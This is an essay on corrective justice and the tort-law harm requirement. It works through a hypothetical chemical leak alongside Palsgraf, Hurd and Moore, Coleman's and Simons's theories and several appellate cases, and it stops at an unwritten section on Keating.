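# Corrective Justice and Wrongful Risk Without Harm

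## What tort law, corrective justice and unrealised risk are

Tort law is the body of law under which one person can sue another for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Torts include battery, deceit, defamation, trespass and negligence. Negligence, which means carelessly injuring another person, produces more lawsuits than any other tort. In common law countries (England and the countries whose legal systems descend from English law), there is no claim in negligence unless someone is hurt. This rule is called the harm requirement. A driver who runs a red light and narrowly misses a pedestrian may be just as careless as one who hits a pedestrian, but the pedestrian who escapes injury has no claim in negligence. An unrealised risk is a risk that someone wrongly imposes on another person but that never leads to the injury it threatened.

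Much of the argument between defenders and critics of the harm requirement depends on corrective justice, which governs the repair of wrongs between two parties, and on some distinctions that everyday speech tends to blur.

### Suing in tort

In a tort case, a plaintiff sues a defendant, who may be a person or a company, and the state need not take part. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but a plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more probably true than not, and any money awarded goes to the plaintiff instead of the treasury. Contract disputes are also private, but contractual duties come from an agreement, while tort duties apply even between strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes tort duties as the minimum that people can demand of each other before they have made any agreement.

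Most tort damages are compensation, meant to put the plaintiff, as far as money can, in the position he or she would have been in without the tort. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court applied that measure to young children whose injuries would shorten their lives. An older decision had refused to award such a child the earnings from the lost years, because a child injured so young had no dependants and never would have any. The majority held that decision wrong and allowed the claim, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary*. The loss is the child's own, whoever else might have lived off the income. The defendants' side had also argued that nobody can know what a small child would have earned. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Supreme Court Holds That Damages for Lost Years Can Be Awarded*, the majority answered that difficulty in working out a figure is no reason to refuse one. Courts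 will therefore accept a good deal of guesswork about the size of a loss, though in that case nobody doubted that there was an injury.

Courts can also order remedies other than compensation. In 2026 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of American law, approved a new volume on tort remedies. According to the ALI Adviser, the volume covers nominal damages (a token sum that records the violation of a right), punitive damages (a sum beyond compensation, to punish and deter outrageous conduct) and injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something), among other topics. The pedestrian who jumped clear has no loss to compensate in the ordinary sense, but that alone does not rule out every other remedy.

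Lawsuits are a bad way to get money to injured people, as the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. pointed out in 1881. They are slow and expensive, and they help only those whose injurer was at fault and can pay. Insurance does the job better, and New Zealand has replaced negligence suits for personal injury with a public scheme. The aim of compensating injured people also doesn't explain why a particular plaintiff should collect from a particular defendant. Economists of law answer that the payment gives people an incentive to take precautions. The main rival answer is corrective justice.

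### The duty before the injury and the duty after it

A tort case involves two different duties. The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner explains how they fit together in *Backwards and Forwards with Tort Law* (2005), where he sets out what he calls the textbook view.

The law imposes a primary duty, such as the duty not to injure your neighbour through carelessness, without asking for your consent. You owe this duty to a particular person, who has a matching right. If you breach it, you then owe that person a secondary duty to repair what you did. Before the breach, the right-holder can ask a court for an injunction, which specifies what you must not do and exposes you to penalties if you do it anyway. After the breach, the right-holder can ask for damages, which turn a vague duty of repair into a sum of money. A judge has discretion to refuse an injunction but must award damages, even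 if only nominal ones, once the plaintiff has proved a tort.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardner uses a lunch date to explain why breaching the duty not to injure someone creates a duty to repair the injury. If you promise to meet someone at noon and are running late, you can no longer keep the promise, but you should still turn up at a quarter past. Your reasons for being there at noon remain, and they are now reasons to do the next best thing. In roughly the same way, repairing an injury is the next best thing to not causing it.

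Some theorists doubt that tort law contains primary duties at all. Large companies often treat the law as a schedule of prices for injuries, and these theorists think it could be described that way. Gardner replies that companies are the wrong people to look at, because a plaintiff who cannot point to a breach of duty has no case for the court to hear, whatever the company was thinking. That seems right as a description of how courts reason, and it matters for unrealised risk. If tort law were only a price list, we could ask whether a near miss ought to have a price, but not whether the careless person had already breached a duty.

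### Corrective, distributive and retributive justice

The idea that repair has its own kind of justice goes back at least to Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he first describes distributive justice, which divides things among people according to some standard of merit. He calls the proportion geometrical because the ratio between people's shares matches the ratio between their merits. If merit means contribution, and Anna put twice as much into a business as Ben, a just division of $90 gives her $60 and him $30. People agree that shares should follow merit, but they disagree about what counts as merit (Aristotle mentions free status, wealth, noble birth and excellence).

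Corrective justice, which Aristotle also describes in *Book 5*, ignores merit. It makes no difference whether a good man has cheated a bad one or a bad man a good one. The law treats them as equals, and only the injury matters. The proportion is arithmetical, and Aristotle pictures it as a line cut into unequal parts. Suppose two people have $100 each and one takes $20 from the other, so that they now hold $120 and $80. The judge removes the $20 by which the larger share exceeds the midpoint and adds it to the smaller. The judge would still move $20 back if they had started with $1,000 and $100, because only the change between them counts.

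This idea fits theft well but wounding less well, since the attacker has not gained what the victim lost, and Aristotle himself admits that "gain" is a strained word there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives an example that shows both the idea's appeal and this limit. Bill steals Alice's computer. He must return it, and if he has broken it he must buy her another, even though that leaves him poorer than before the theft. He owes her this even if she was richer than she deserved. Giving her a computer that belongs to Charles, who is richer still and deserves it even less, would not settle the matter, because Bill is the one who owes her. If Alice instead loses her computer in a boating accident, she might have a claim under an insurance scheme, but she has no claim of corrective justice against anyone.

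Gardner (2011), in *What is Tort Law For?*, argues that a rule of corrective justice gives a reason for moving something *back*. He considers it too loose to describe corrective justice as justice between two people, or as justice that looks to the past. A gift involves only two people and "finders keepers" looks to the past, yet rules about giving and finding settle who gets something in the first place. Gardner also points out that naming a kind of justice does not defend it, which defenders of corrective justice sometimes overlook. Perhaps we should treat every loss, including losses from accidents, as if it were being allocated for the first time. That conclusion would be surprising, but those who reject it need to explain what is wrong with it.

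Retributive justice concerns punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) defines it by three claims: people who culpably commit certain wrongs deserve to suffer in proportion to them, it is right or good in itself for a legitimate authority to punish them, and it is wrong to punish anyone without desert or beyond it. Because none of these claims requires compensating a victim, retributive justice can account for near misses much more easily than corrective justice can. A man who shoots at someone and misses seems to deserve punishment, and criminal law has a category for attempts, which negligence law lacks. But even if the driver deserves to suffer for running the light, it doesn't follow that the pedestrian should be able to sue, because the driver could pay a fine to the state instead.

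### Risk, harm, wrong and loss

A risk, here, is a chance of future injury. It should be judged at the moment of acting, before anyone knows the outcome. Simons (1999), in *Negligence*, suggests imagining that we stop the videotape when the driver decides to speed and ask whether she should have acted differently. He warns that this is hard to do, because people who learn that a decision ended badly rate its original risk much higher than people who hear only about the decision. This bias presumably makes near misses look more innocent than they were.

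A harm makes someone worse off. A wrong violates a right that someone has, or a duty owed to that person. A loss is what a setback costs, counted in money. Usually they arrive in a bundle, as when a careless driver breaks your leg and you miss a month's wages, but each can turn up alone:

- *Risk.* A careful driver on a dry road imposes a tiny risk of death on every cyclist she passes. She hurts none of them and costs them nothing, and since the risk is a reasonable one she does not wrong them either.
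- *Harm.* A man wakes up on a Sunday with a migraine that nobody caused. He is worse off, though he loses no pay and has nobody to complain about.
- *Wrong.* A stranger takes a short cut across your field without permission while you are away, and disturbs nothing. This is a trespass, even though you are no worse off for it.
- *Loss.* A billionaire drops a dollar coin down a grating. She is a dollar poorer and her life goes exactly as well as before.

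Suppose someone carelessly damages the only bridge to an island, and the shopkeepers there lose customers and money. They cannot legally recover that money unless they own the bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one explanation, that the damage violated the bridge owner's right but none of the shopkeepers' rights. So a person can suffer a serious loss through someone else's carelessness without being wronged.

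The driver who runs the red light and hits nobody is harder to classify. He imposed an unreasonable risk but, on the usual understanding, caused no harm or loss. People disagree about whether he wronged the pedestrian. "Negligent" can describe either the way he drove or the tort of injuring someone by driving that way, so it is clearer to call his driving careless and keep "negligence" for the tort.

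### The chemical release

Suppose a chemical plant skips the maintenance on a valve, and the valve leaks toxic gas over a street where 100 people live. Each neighbour now has a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling fatally ill, regardless of whether the others do. Suppose also that the gas has no other effects. It leaves no mark on anyone's body or property, and no one loses sleep or pays for a medical test.

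Each neighbour has a 0.999 chance of escaping, so the chance that all 100 escape is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. Now value each death at $5 million, a round figure chosen for convenience. The expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, is

0.001 × $5,000,000 = $5,000 for each neighbour, and 100 × $5,000 = $500,000 for the street.

That $500,000 is an average, and no street loses that amount. If 1,000 plants had identical valves and stood on identical streets, nobody would fall ill on about 905 of the streets. On each of the other 95 or so, one person would die, or occasionally more. The roughly 100 deaths would be worth $500 million, or $500,000 per plant. Although all the plants were equally careless, under the harm requirement those on the 905 streets without illness would owe no damages for negligence, while each of the others would face claims for $5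 million or more.

Take one of the lucky streets. Decades have passed, the danger is over and everybody is fine. What does the plant owe the neighbours?

The usual measure of compensation seems to give zero, because the neighbours' health and finances are what they would have been if the valve had held. Aristotle's line doesn't help much either, because the money the plant gained by saving on maintenance did not come from the neighbours. Any claim they have must therefore rest on something other than an ordinary loss.

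Whether the plant wronged the neighbours is a separate question from whether the law should give them a remedy. The first depends a good deal on what the plant's primary duty was. If it was a duty not to injure them through carelessness, the plant seems to have kept it, by luck, but if it was a duty not to endanger them through carelessness, the plant broke it on the day the valve failed. The second question depends partly on matters irrelevant to the first, such as the cost of lawsuits, what a court could sensibly order, and whether a safety inspector would do better.

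Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2022) want to abolish the harm requirement. They argue that exposing someone to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk is a moral wrong to that person whatever happens next, but they argue separately about efficiency and administrative costs, and about which remedies would suit. Simons agrees that careless conduct can be morally negligent even when it hurts nobody, but thinks compensation after an injury is ordinarily the only feasible remedy for isolated careless acts.

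Answering no to the first question does not settle the second either. A legislature might let each neighbour collect $5,000 just to give someone a reason to report leaking valves, without taking a view on whether the plant had wronged any of them.

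## Why careless conduct without injury is not negligence in law

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove four things, which lawyers call the elements of the tort. Most American states and the leading textbooks list them in much the same way, as Adar and Perry report:

1. The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty to take care.
2. The defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would.
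3. The plaintiff suffered an injury.
4. The breach caused the injury.

The neighbours of the chemical plant can prove duty and breach. The managers could foresee that a leaking valve would endanger people in the street, so they owed each of the 100 a duty of care, which they breached by skipping the maintenance. On a street where nobody falls ill, the claims fail for lack of an injury, and the question of causation doesn't arise. If someone does fall ill, she can prove all four elements provided her doctors can trace the illness to the gas, but neighbours who breathed the same gas and stayed well have no claim.

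Adar and Perry think this list is inconsistent. A plant that has breached a duty it owed to a neighbour seems to have wronged him already, yet under the injury element he cannot complain unless he is injured. A defender of the rule can reply that "breach" is a loose label, because a careless act is only half of what it takes to violate a duty not to injure people carelessly. That reply removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the duty ought to have that content.

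### Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad

Lawyers often sum up the limits of negligence with the English writer Frederick Pollock's maxim that proof of "negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do". The maxim owes much of its fame to Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion for New York's highest court in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (Cardozo, 1928).

Helen Palsgraf was waiting for a train on a station platform when a man carrying a small package wrapped in newspaper jumped onto a different train as it was pulling out. One guard reached out to help him in, another pushed him from behind, and the package fell onto the rails. Nothing about it suggested that it contained fireworks. They exploded, and the shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, and they struck Palsgraf. A jury awarded her $6,000, but Cardozo's court reversed the award by four votes to three.

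Cardozo reasoned that the guards may have been careless about the man's package but not towards Palsgraf, because nobody could have foreseen that dropping it would endanger a woman standing so far away. She could not base her claim on a wrong to someone else. In his view, an act is careless only towards the people it foreseeably endangers. Driving at reckless speed through a crowded street is wrongful because of the other people there, while the same driving on a race course would not be.

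Judge William Andrews, dissenting, rejected Cardozo's account of the duty. He thought everyone owes the world at large a duty not to threaten other people's safety unreasonably. In his view, someone who drives recklessly down Broadway is negligent whether he hits an approaching car or misses it by an inch, and he wrongs even people who might have been there but were not. Andrews concluded that the railroad should pay anyone injured by its guards' carelessness, up to the point where courts stop tracing consequences. Lawyers call this limit proximate cause, and Andrews admitted that judges set it by "practical politics", not logic.

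Andrews says that a plaintiff who wants damages must show an injury caused by the negligence, as well as the negligence itself, so the driver of the other car on Broadway cannot sue after the near miss. People who build a dam on bad foundations are negligent from the start, but they become liable only when the foundations give way and the water damages something downstream. Both judges took the harm requirement for granted and had no need to defend it, because the scales had plainly hurt Palsgraf.

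### Two rules under one maxim

Lawyers use the maxim about "negligence in the air" to express two different rules. The first, which Cardozo applied in Palsgraf, is that the defendant must have been careless towards this particular plaintiff. The second, the harm requirement, is that the carelessness must have injured the plaintiff.

Palsgraf was injured, but on Cardozo's view nobody had been careless towards her. The plant was careless towards all the neighbours on a lucky street, though none of them was injured. Cardozo's rule would not bar their claims, but the harm requirement would, so his rule does not entail that requirement.

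If anything, Cardozo's reasoning seems to count against the harm requirement. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. If the foreseeable risk defines the duty, the plant seems to have violated its duty on the day the valve leaked, whatever happened afterwards. The harm requirement follows only if each neighbour has a right not to be carelessly injured but no right not to be carelessly endangered. Cardozo did say that negligence is not a tort unless it violates a right, and that the right in Palsgraf's case was a right to bodily security, but he did not argue that a near miss does not violate that right.

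### Hurd and Moore's attack on Cardozo

Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, reject Cardozo's rule but keep the harm requirement. They begin by separating three ways of calling someone negligent. A person *x* can be simply negligent (N*x*), negligent towards a person *y* (N*xy*), or negligent towards *y* with respect to a harm *z* (N*xyz*). Cardozo's decision depends on N*xy*, and some of his remarks suggest N*xyz*.

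An old example shows what N*xyz* would mean in practice. Someone gives a child a loaded revolver to carry, and the child drops it. The gun crushes one bystander's foot and goes off, wounding another. Only the bystander who was shot can recover, because the danger of a shooting, not the gun's weight, made it careless to hand the gun to a child.

Hurd and Moore think this whole approach fails. They doubt we can pick out the one risk that made an act careless, because we judge carelessness by weighing all of the act's risks together. They also object that the approach lets people avoid paying for harm they culpably caused, and that it does not fit the decisions courts reach when they ask about proximate cause instead.

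Part of their argument bears directly on near misses. They find two claims in Cardozo's opinion, that every duty is owed to someone in particular and that the duty in negligence is a duty not to create risks. They accept the first, following the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who analysed legal rights as relations between pairs of people. But they point out that Andrews can accept it too, because his duty to the world is a bundle of separate duties, one to each person alive, and the railroad owed one of them to Palsgraf. Cardozo and Andrews therefore disagree about what the duty requires.

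Hurd and Moore argue that the duty in negligence requires people not to cause harm. They start from the moral prohibition on killing. Good enough consequences can justify risking someone's death, as when a city allows tall buildings or raises a speed limit, but they cannot justify killing someone intentionally. They conclude that the strict prohibition must apply to causing death, not to risking it. Hurd and Moore concede that the duties in negligence may be less strict, but they still think those duties concern harm.

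They also argue that risk exists only relative to what somebody knows. God, knowing what will and won't happen, would see no risks. To hit someone with a risk is "to hit the other with nothing at all". A person who takes an unreasonable risk is blameworthy but violates nobody's rights unless the harm occurs.

Hurd and Moore's view has a strange result when applied to the 1,000 chemical plants. The 95 or so plants on the unlucky streets violated a duty when they let the gas escape, because it was already true that someone would die of it. The other 905 violated no duty, although their managers knew the same things and made the same choices. Hurd and Moore are willing to accept such results. They say that a later event can make an earlier act wrong, and that this does not unfairly surprise anyone, because a careful person has to estimate the same probabilities whether the duty is to avoid harm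 or to avoid risk.

The argument from speed limits is weak against a duty not to impose *unreasonable* risks. If the benefits of a higher speed limit justify the additional deaths, the risk is reasonable and the duty doesn't forbid it. The argument from knowledge is better, but it doesn't show that risking can never be a wrong. Whether a statement is a lie also depends on what the speaker believes. Suppose a seller tells you that a car has never been in a crash, believing that it has, and by luck the statement turns out to be true. The seller has plausibly still wronged you.

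### What the courts say

American judges often state the harm requirement bluntly. Adar and Perry quote the federal appeals court in Chicago, which wrote "No injury, no tort" in 2002. Two years earlier, the same court had said that a pedestrian has no contingent claim against drivers who might hit him.

In *Lowe v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2008), Patricia Lowe alleged that cigarette manufacturers' negligence had significantly increased her risk of lung cancer, but not that it had physically harmed her yet. She had smoked more than five pack-years of cigarettes (one pack-year is a pack a day for a year). She asked for a court-supervised programme of scans and help with quitting for herself and about 400,000 other Oregonians. The Oregon Supreme Court held that she had no claim even if everything she alleged was true. Neither the threat of future physical harm nor the cost of the scans was enough,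 the latter because a person is not ordinarily liable for carelessly causing a stranger a purely financial loss.

The Oregon Supreme Court based the rule about threats on its own earlier decisions and on a standard treatise, which gives a mostly historical explanation. Negligence grew out of an old form of lawsuit, the action on the case, in which the plaintiff had to prove damage, and the requirement survived when the old form disappeared. For the same reason, a negligence plaintiff without a loss cannot collect even nominal damages. This history helps explain where the rule came from but does little to justify it.

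The history of the English action on the case cannot fully explain the harm requirement. French and German law did not grow out of that action, and Adar and Perry note that both make harm a key element of liability for fault. The French civil code obliges a person whose fault causes damage to repair it, and carelessness counts as fault. The German code gives people a claim against anyone who unlawfully injures their life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right, whether on purpose or through carelessness. Neither code has the common law's separate element of a duty of care, so Adar and Perry concede that their charge of inconsistency does not directly apply there. Both legal traditions could be mistaken, but their agreement suggests that the harm requirement is based on more than the habits of English lawyers.

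The rule helps victims in one practical way. The Oregon Supreme Court explained that a claim does not arise until the plaintiff suffers an actual loss, so the time limit for suing does not start until then either. A neighbour who falls ill twenty years after the leak has not lost her claim by waiting. If breathing the gas were itself the tort, a court might count the time from the day of the leak.

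The line between risk and injury can also be hard to draw. Justice Walters agreed that Lowe had no claim, but stressed that the Oregon Supreme Court had not defined "present physical harm". In her view, a physical impact or a harmful physical effect should be enough, even before any symptoms appear. For example, someone who is hit on the head can sue for the cost of tests even if the tests find nothing. The chemical release avoids this difficulty only because the gas has no physical effect on anyone; if it had damaged a few cells in a neighbour's lungs, he might have a claim on her approach.

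In *Atlantic Lottery v Babstock* (2020), Canada's highest court went further than Oregon's. The case concerned video lottery terminals, electronic gambling machines usually found in bars. The Atlantic Lottery Corporation approves their licences in Newfoundland and Labrador, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020). Players alleged that the machines were dangerous and deceptive, and asked for the corporation's profits instead of compensation for their own losses. The Canadian Bar Association's *Atlantic Lottery Corp v Babstock* explains that a lower court had allowed this, holding that people who allege negligence need not prove damage if they seek the defendant's gains.

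All nine judges of the Supreme Court disagreed with the lower court about negligence, though they split five to four over a separate claim for breach of contract. "There is no right to be free from the prospect of damage," the court wrote, in a passage that *Waiver of tort is dead, long live waiver of tort!* (Veel, 2020) quotes at length. The court reasoned that people have a right only not to suffer damage from unreasonable risk, and it cited two legal scholars, Robert Stevens, who explains torts as violations of rights, and Ernest Weinrib, who sees the defendant's wrong and the plaintiff's injury as two sides of one injustice. An order to hand over the profits would be a remedy for what the court called "legal nothingness" if the players had no right against the risk alone.

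Veel also reports the practical objection that if players could claim the profits without having lost anything, the first to win a judgment could take all the profits. This is a problem for orders to hand over profits, but it would not arise if a court awarded each player a separate sum for the risk to that player.

The Canadian judges described negligence "in the air" as the mere creation of risk and said that it is not wrongful conduct. Cardozo used the phrase differently. His test was whether the plaintiff was among the people endangered, and the players would have passed it if the machines were as dangerous as they alleged. The case against them depends instead on the claim about rights, which Cardozo never defended. Some judges who apply the harm requirement do not accept that claim. The Chicago court said in 1997 that speeding is "wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured", a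 remark that Adar and Perry quote.

### Attempted crimes and unfinished torts

Lawyers call crimes such as attempted murder inchoate because a person can commit them without causing the harm the law is meant to prevent. Many American states also make it a crime, called reckless endangerment, to consciously take an unjustified risk of killing or seriously injuring someone. A driver who runs a red light because he wasn't paying attention commits neither crime, since an attempt requires intention and recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

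In tort law, by contrast, "there are no inchoate torts", according to Goldberg and Zipursky's *Unrealized Torts* (2002). Assault fits this rule, even though you can sue a man who swings a punch at you and misses. You can sue him only if you saw the punch coming, so if he swings from behind and you never notice, he has not committed assault. Hurd and Moore explain that the apprehension of being hit is itself a kind of harm. The tort is therefore complete when you see the fist, and is not a failed version of another tort.

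Goldberg and Zipursky think the absence of inchoate torts is hard to explain if the point of tort law is to deter careless conduct. Deterrence doesn't seem to require an injury, and drivers can be fined for speeding even if they hurt no one. Economists partly answer this by pointing out that, on average, plants would pay the same amount whether they paid for each death or compensated every street for the risk. The incentive is the same in theory, as long as the unlucky plants can afford to pay and the victims' families can prove what caused the deaths. Goldberg and Zipursky prefer the explanation that tort law exists to let the victims of wrongs act against the people who wronged them, which means that a person whom nobody has yet wronged has no one to act against.

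Tort law differs from criminal law partly because its claims are private. A prosecutor acts for the public, so the state can punish a man who shoots and misses without deciding whether he violated the intended victim's rights. Hurd and Moore say that the criminal law here punishes culpability alone. A tort plaintiff, as Cardozo insisted, sues for the breach of a duty owed to the plaintiff personally. Tort law therefore needs a victim, but that requirement doesn't settle who counts as one. If a pedestrian has a right not to be carelessly endangered, then a driver who runs a red light in front of her has already completed a wrong against her, just as a stranger does by walking across her field.

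## Coleman's view: the duty to repair wrongful losses

The American legal philosopher Jules Coleman holds that corrective justice requires people to repair the wrongful losses for which they are responsible. Nobody on the lucky streets lost anything, so the plants there have nothing to repair. Coleman took some time to reach this view, and before he did, he rejected a rival view that would have been more favourable to the neighbours.

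### The annulment view

When a court orders a careless driver to pay a pedestrian, it decides that the pedestrian should receive money, that the driver should pay some, and that the pedestrian's money should come from the driver. In a 1982 article, Coleman treated these as separate issues. He argued that corrective justice requires wrongful losses and wrongful gains to be annulled, or cancelled. But as Sherwin summarises the argument in *Why Is Corrective Justice Just?*, corrective justice does not require the person who caused a loss to cancel it.

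The separation helps with a problem in Aristotle's account, which is that losses and gains seldom match. If a plant saves $20,000 on maintenance and a neighbour dies as a result, the gain is $20,000 and the loss is $5 million. Transferring the gain to the victim's side would leave most of the loss unrepaired.

The annulment view also allows a wide choice of methods, some of which Gardner (2012) lists in *Corrective Justice, Corrected*. Each wrongdoer could repay his own victim, a court could match victims with wrongdoers at random, or all the wrongdoers could pay into a pool that compensates all the victims. Some methods will be cheaper than others, but any of them satisfies corrective justice as long as the losses and gains disappear.

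If each of the 1,000 plants paid $500,000 into a fund, the fund could cover the deaths on all the streets. Charging a lucky plant is therefore compatible with the annulment view, and Christopher Schroeder later proposed a pool of roughly this kind. But the lucky plant's money would go to bereaved families on other streets, and its own neighbours would still get nothing.

### Why Coleman gave it up

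In July 1990 Coleman presented a draft defence of the annulment view to a group of philosophers in Oxford. Objections from Joseph Raz and Stephen Perry (a different Perry from Adar's co-author) persuaded him that the view was wrong. Gardner, who was there, reports that the reasons Coleman gave in print were that the annulment view could not separate corrective from distributive justice and did not make repair the duty of anyone in particular.

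The second reason is that the annulment view implies that someone ought to remove the loss, but not that the careless driver has to do it. Coleman illustrated the problem with two examples in *The Practice of Corrective Justice* (1995). If a hurricane wrecks your house, everyone in your community has a reason to help you, though none of them caused the damage. If a friend promises to meet you for lunch, the friend has a reason to turn up that nobody else has. The annulment view makes an injury look more like the hurricane, but Coleman thinks a duty of corrective justice resembles the promise, because it falls on a specific person.

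Gardner thinks neither reason is very good. He imagines two children dividing a cake into uneven slices. One rule would give first choice to the child whose preferred slice the other grabbed yesterday. The annulment view counts this as a rule of corrective justice because it offsets a wrongful loss, but it would not count a rule of equal shares as one. So the view does distinguish corrective from distributive justice, and Coleman never explained why that distinction isn't worth drawing. In the 1992 critique *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, Simons adds that duties of distributive justice can fall on specific people too, such as parents, who have to treat their own children fairly relative to one another.

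These are fair criticisms of how Coleman put his case, but the basic complaint still holds. A pedestrian with a broken leg thinks the driver owes her something a bystander does not, and the annulment view does not explain this. Alexander (1992), in *Foreword*, is sceptical about much of corrective justice but agrees with Coleman here. He argues that if corrective justice is a distinct kind of justice at all, it must give the wrongdoer a special reason to cancel the loss.

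### The mixed conception

Coleman called the alternative the relational view and associated it with Ernest Weinrib. On this view, the wrongdoer has a duty to put the wrong right. Simons reports that Coleman objected to it because it ties the duty to the wrong and not to the loss. A wrongdoer might put the wrong right by apologising or accepting punishment, and the injured person might never get any money. The relational view could also impose a duty on a careless person who had harmed nobody.

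For anyone who thinks the plant owes its lucky neighbours something, that last consequence is an attraction. Coleman counted it against the view.

In *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), Coleman combined the two views into what he called the mixed conception. He kept the annulment view's idea that corrective justice is about wrongful losses and added the relational view's idea that a particular person has the duty to repair them. In *Risks, Wrongs, and Responsibility*, a review of the book, Postema stresses how narrow this duty is. It covers only wrongful losses, not the wrongs themselves, and falls only on those responsible for the losses.

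A loss is usually wrongful because someone unjustifiably set back an interest that the victim was entitled to pursue. In Postema's example of a pizza parlour, a competitor who ruins the owner by spreading lies about the state of the kitchen causes a wrongful loss, but one who does so by making better pizza does not. Coleman also counts losses from justified invasions of a right as wrongful. In the Minnesota case *Vincent v Lake Erie* (1910), a ship stayed tied to someone else's dock through a storm, which saved the ship but damaged the dock. The shipowner had acted reasonably but still had to pay for the damage.

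In accident cases, being responsible for a loss takes more than causing it. Suppose you knock a stranger down in a crowded street through no fault of your own. Coleman thinks common decency may require you to help him up and wait for the ambulance, but you owe him compensation only if you acted wrongfully. The fault has to lie in what you did, so you can be at fault even if you are not a careless person.

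Coleman kept one part of the annulment view. He compares the duty of repair to a debt, which anyone can pay off on the debtor's behalf. If a public insurance scheme fully compensates a dead neighbour's family, the plant's duty to them ends. Sherwin infers that the theory depends mainly on the victim's claim to compensation and only secondarily on the injurer's responsibility. If so, that would help explain why Coleman's theory offers so little to people who escaped without a loss.

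Coleman kept the mixed conception in *The Practice of Principle* (2001) but mainly changed what he used it to explain. *Risks and Wrongs* had described tort law as a mixture of markets and morals, in which corrective justice accounts for the core and economics accounts for much of the law on defective products. The later book, as quoted in Keating (2012), *The Priority of Respect Over Repair*, treats harm, cause, repair and fault as concepts that "hang together" because they all reflect the principle of corrective justice. This makes the harm requirement seem harder to remove, since without harm it is hard to see what "repair" would mean. But this is a point about how the existing law fits together, and a critic who thinks that law is unjust can accept it.

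### Why a near miss creates no duty of repair

Coleman's position on the lucky streets comes down to a short argument:

1. Corrective justice requires people to repair only the wrongful losses for which they are responsible.
2. There is no wrongful loss unless somebody has lost something.
3. The neighbours on a lucky street have lost nothing.
4. So the plant is not responsible for any wrongful loss of theirs.
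5. So corrective justice does not require the plant to repair anything for them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it would follow even if the managers had been reckless. The second premise is true by definition. The third is true if we count only losses to the neighbours' health, money and peace of mind, but it also assumes that being exposed to a 1-in-1,000 risk of death is not itself a loss. Simons points out that Coleman does not argue that creating a risk is a harm, and at one point suggests the idea is problematic. Someone who thinks the risk is itself a loss could reject the third premise and keep the rest of Coleman's theory.

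Coleman's argument leaves open whether the plant wronged the neighbours. Hurd and Moore, and the Supreme Court of Canada, defend the harm requirement by denying that anyone has a right against mere risk. Coleman does not need that claim, because on his view corrective justice deals with the loss and leaves any wrong to other responses, such as punishment.

Coleman uses "wrongdoing" in two ways. He defines it as the unjustified *harming* of someone's interests, which would mean that a careless driver who hits nobody has done no wrong. But elsewhere, as Simons notices, he describes careless driving as wrongdoing that sometimes causes a loss and sometimes doesn't. The conclusion about repair is the same either way.

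This makes Coleman's argument easier to accept than Hurd and Moore's, but it proves less. It explains why the neighbours should not receive compensation, but not why the harm requirement also denies them nominal damages, which are not meant to repair a loss.

### Simons's objection

Simons disagrees with Coleman's starting point. He thinks the primary duty in negligence is to avoid faulty conduct, and that the duty to compensate is only one of the secondary duties that could support it.

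He argues for this by asking what we would like people to do. The plant could maintain the valve, neglect it and pay for any harm, or neglect it and pay nothing. We would prefer it to maintain the valve, even if it would otherwise compensate every victim in full. The law also makes a blasting company pay for the damage it causes, however careful it is, but we are content for a careful company to go on blasting and paying. If negligence law imposed only a duty to repair losses, we would be equally content for the plant to neglect the valve and pay.

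Compensation is then a second-best response for when it is too late to prevent the careless act. Simons thinks corrective justice could also allow a court to order the plant to stop, make it pay for the risk, or require it to show in advance, with a bond or insurance, that it could pay for an accident. He grants that charging for risk would usually be expensive and impractical, but that doesn't make it inconsistent with corrective justice.

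Coleman replied that these remedies don't *correct* anything. An injunction addresses future conduct, and a payment for risk doesn't reduce any loss. Simons answers that the injustice is the violation of the victim's right, and that a remedy need only protect or restore the relationship that the violation upsets. If we could predict that a man was about to drive drunk, an order keeping him off the road would protect that relationship, even though there would be no past injustice to correct.

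Coleman has the stronger argument about what "corrective" means, but it doesn't settle what the plant owes. Some other kind of justice could still require the plant to pay its neighbours for the risk, and they would have little reason to care whether that payment counted as corrective.

A more serious gap in Simons's argument is that he sometimes describes the primary duty as a duty not to cause unjustifiable harm and sometimes as a duty not to engage in faulty conduct. The difference hardly matters for an injunction, since fixing the valve satisfies both duties, but it matters a great deal on a lucky street after the danger has passed, where the plant has broken only the second duty. Simons acknowledges in a footnote that the choice makes a difference if the law allows claims for risk alone. His test about what we would prefer does not settle which duty is the right one. Someone who cared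 only about actual injuries would also want the valve maintained, because nobody knows in advance which streets will be lucky.

He is also unsure what it means that different people hold the two rights. Before the leak, all 100 neighbours could ask for an injunction, but once one of them falls ill, only she can claim damages for the illness. The right to damages may therefore not come from the right they all shared.

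Simons and Coleman also disagree about some real cases, including those over DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women and that injured some of their daughters many years later. By then the daughters often could not tell which company had made the pills. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share, though a company could avoid liability by proving that it had not supplied the pills. New York's highest court removed that defense in *Hymowitz v Eli Lilly* (1989).

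Coleman thinks these courts created pools of careless companies, which may be good policy but is not corrective justice. Simons thinks the decisions could be corrective justice if the relevant harm is the creation of a risk. Coleman asks why courts then don't charge for risk in every negligence case. Simons replies that charging for risk costs more, and that ordinary compensation is usually adequate. Even if he is right, the cases would not be enough to support the neighbours' claim because, as Simons notes, each daughter still had to prove that somebody's DES had injured her.

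### Keating's objection

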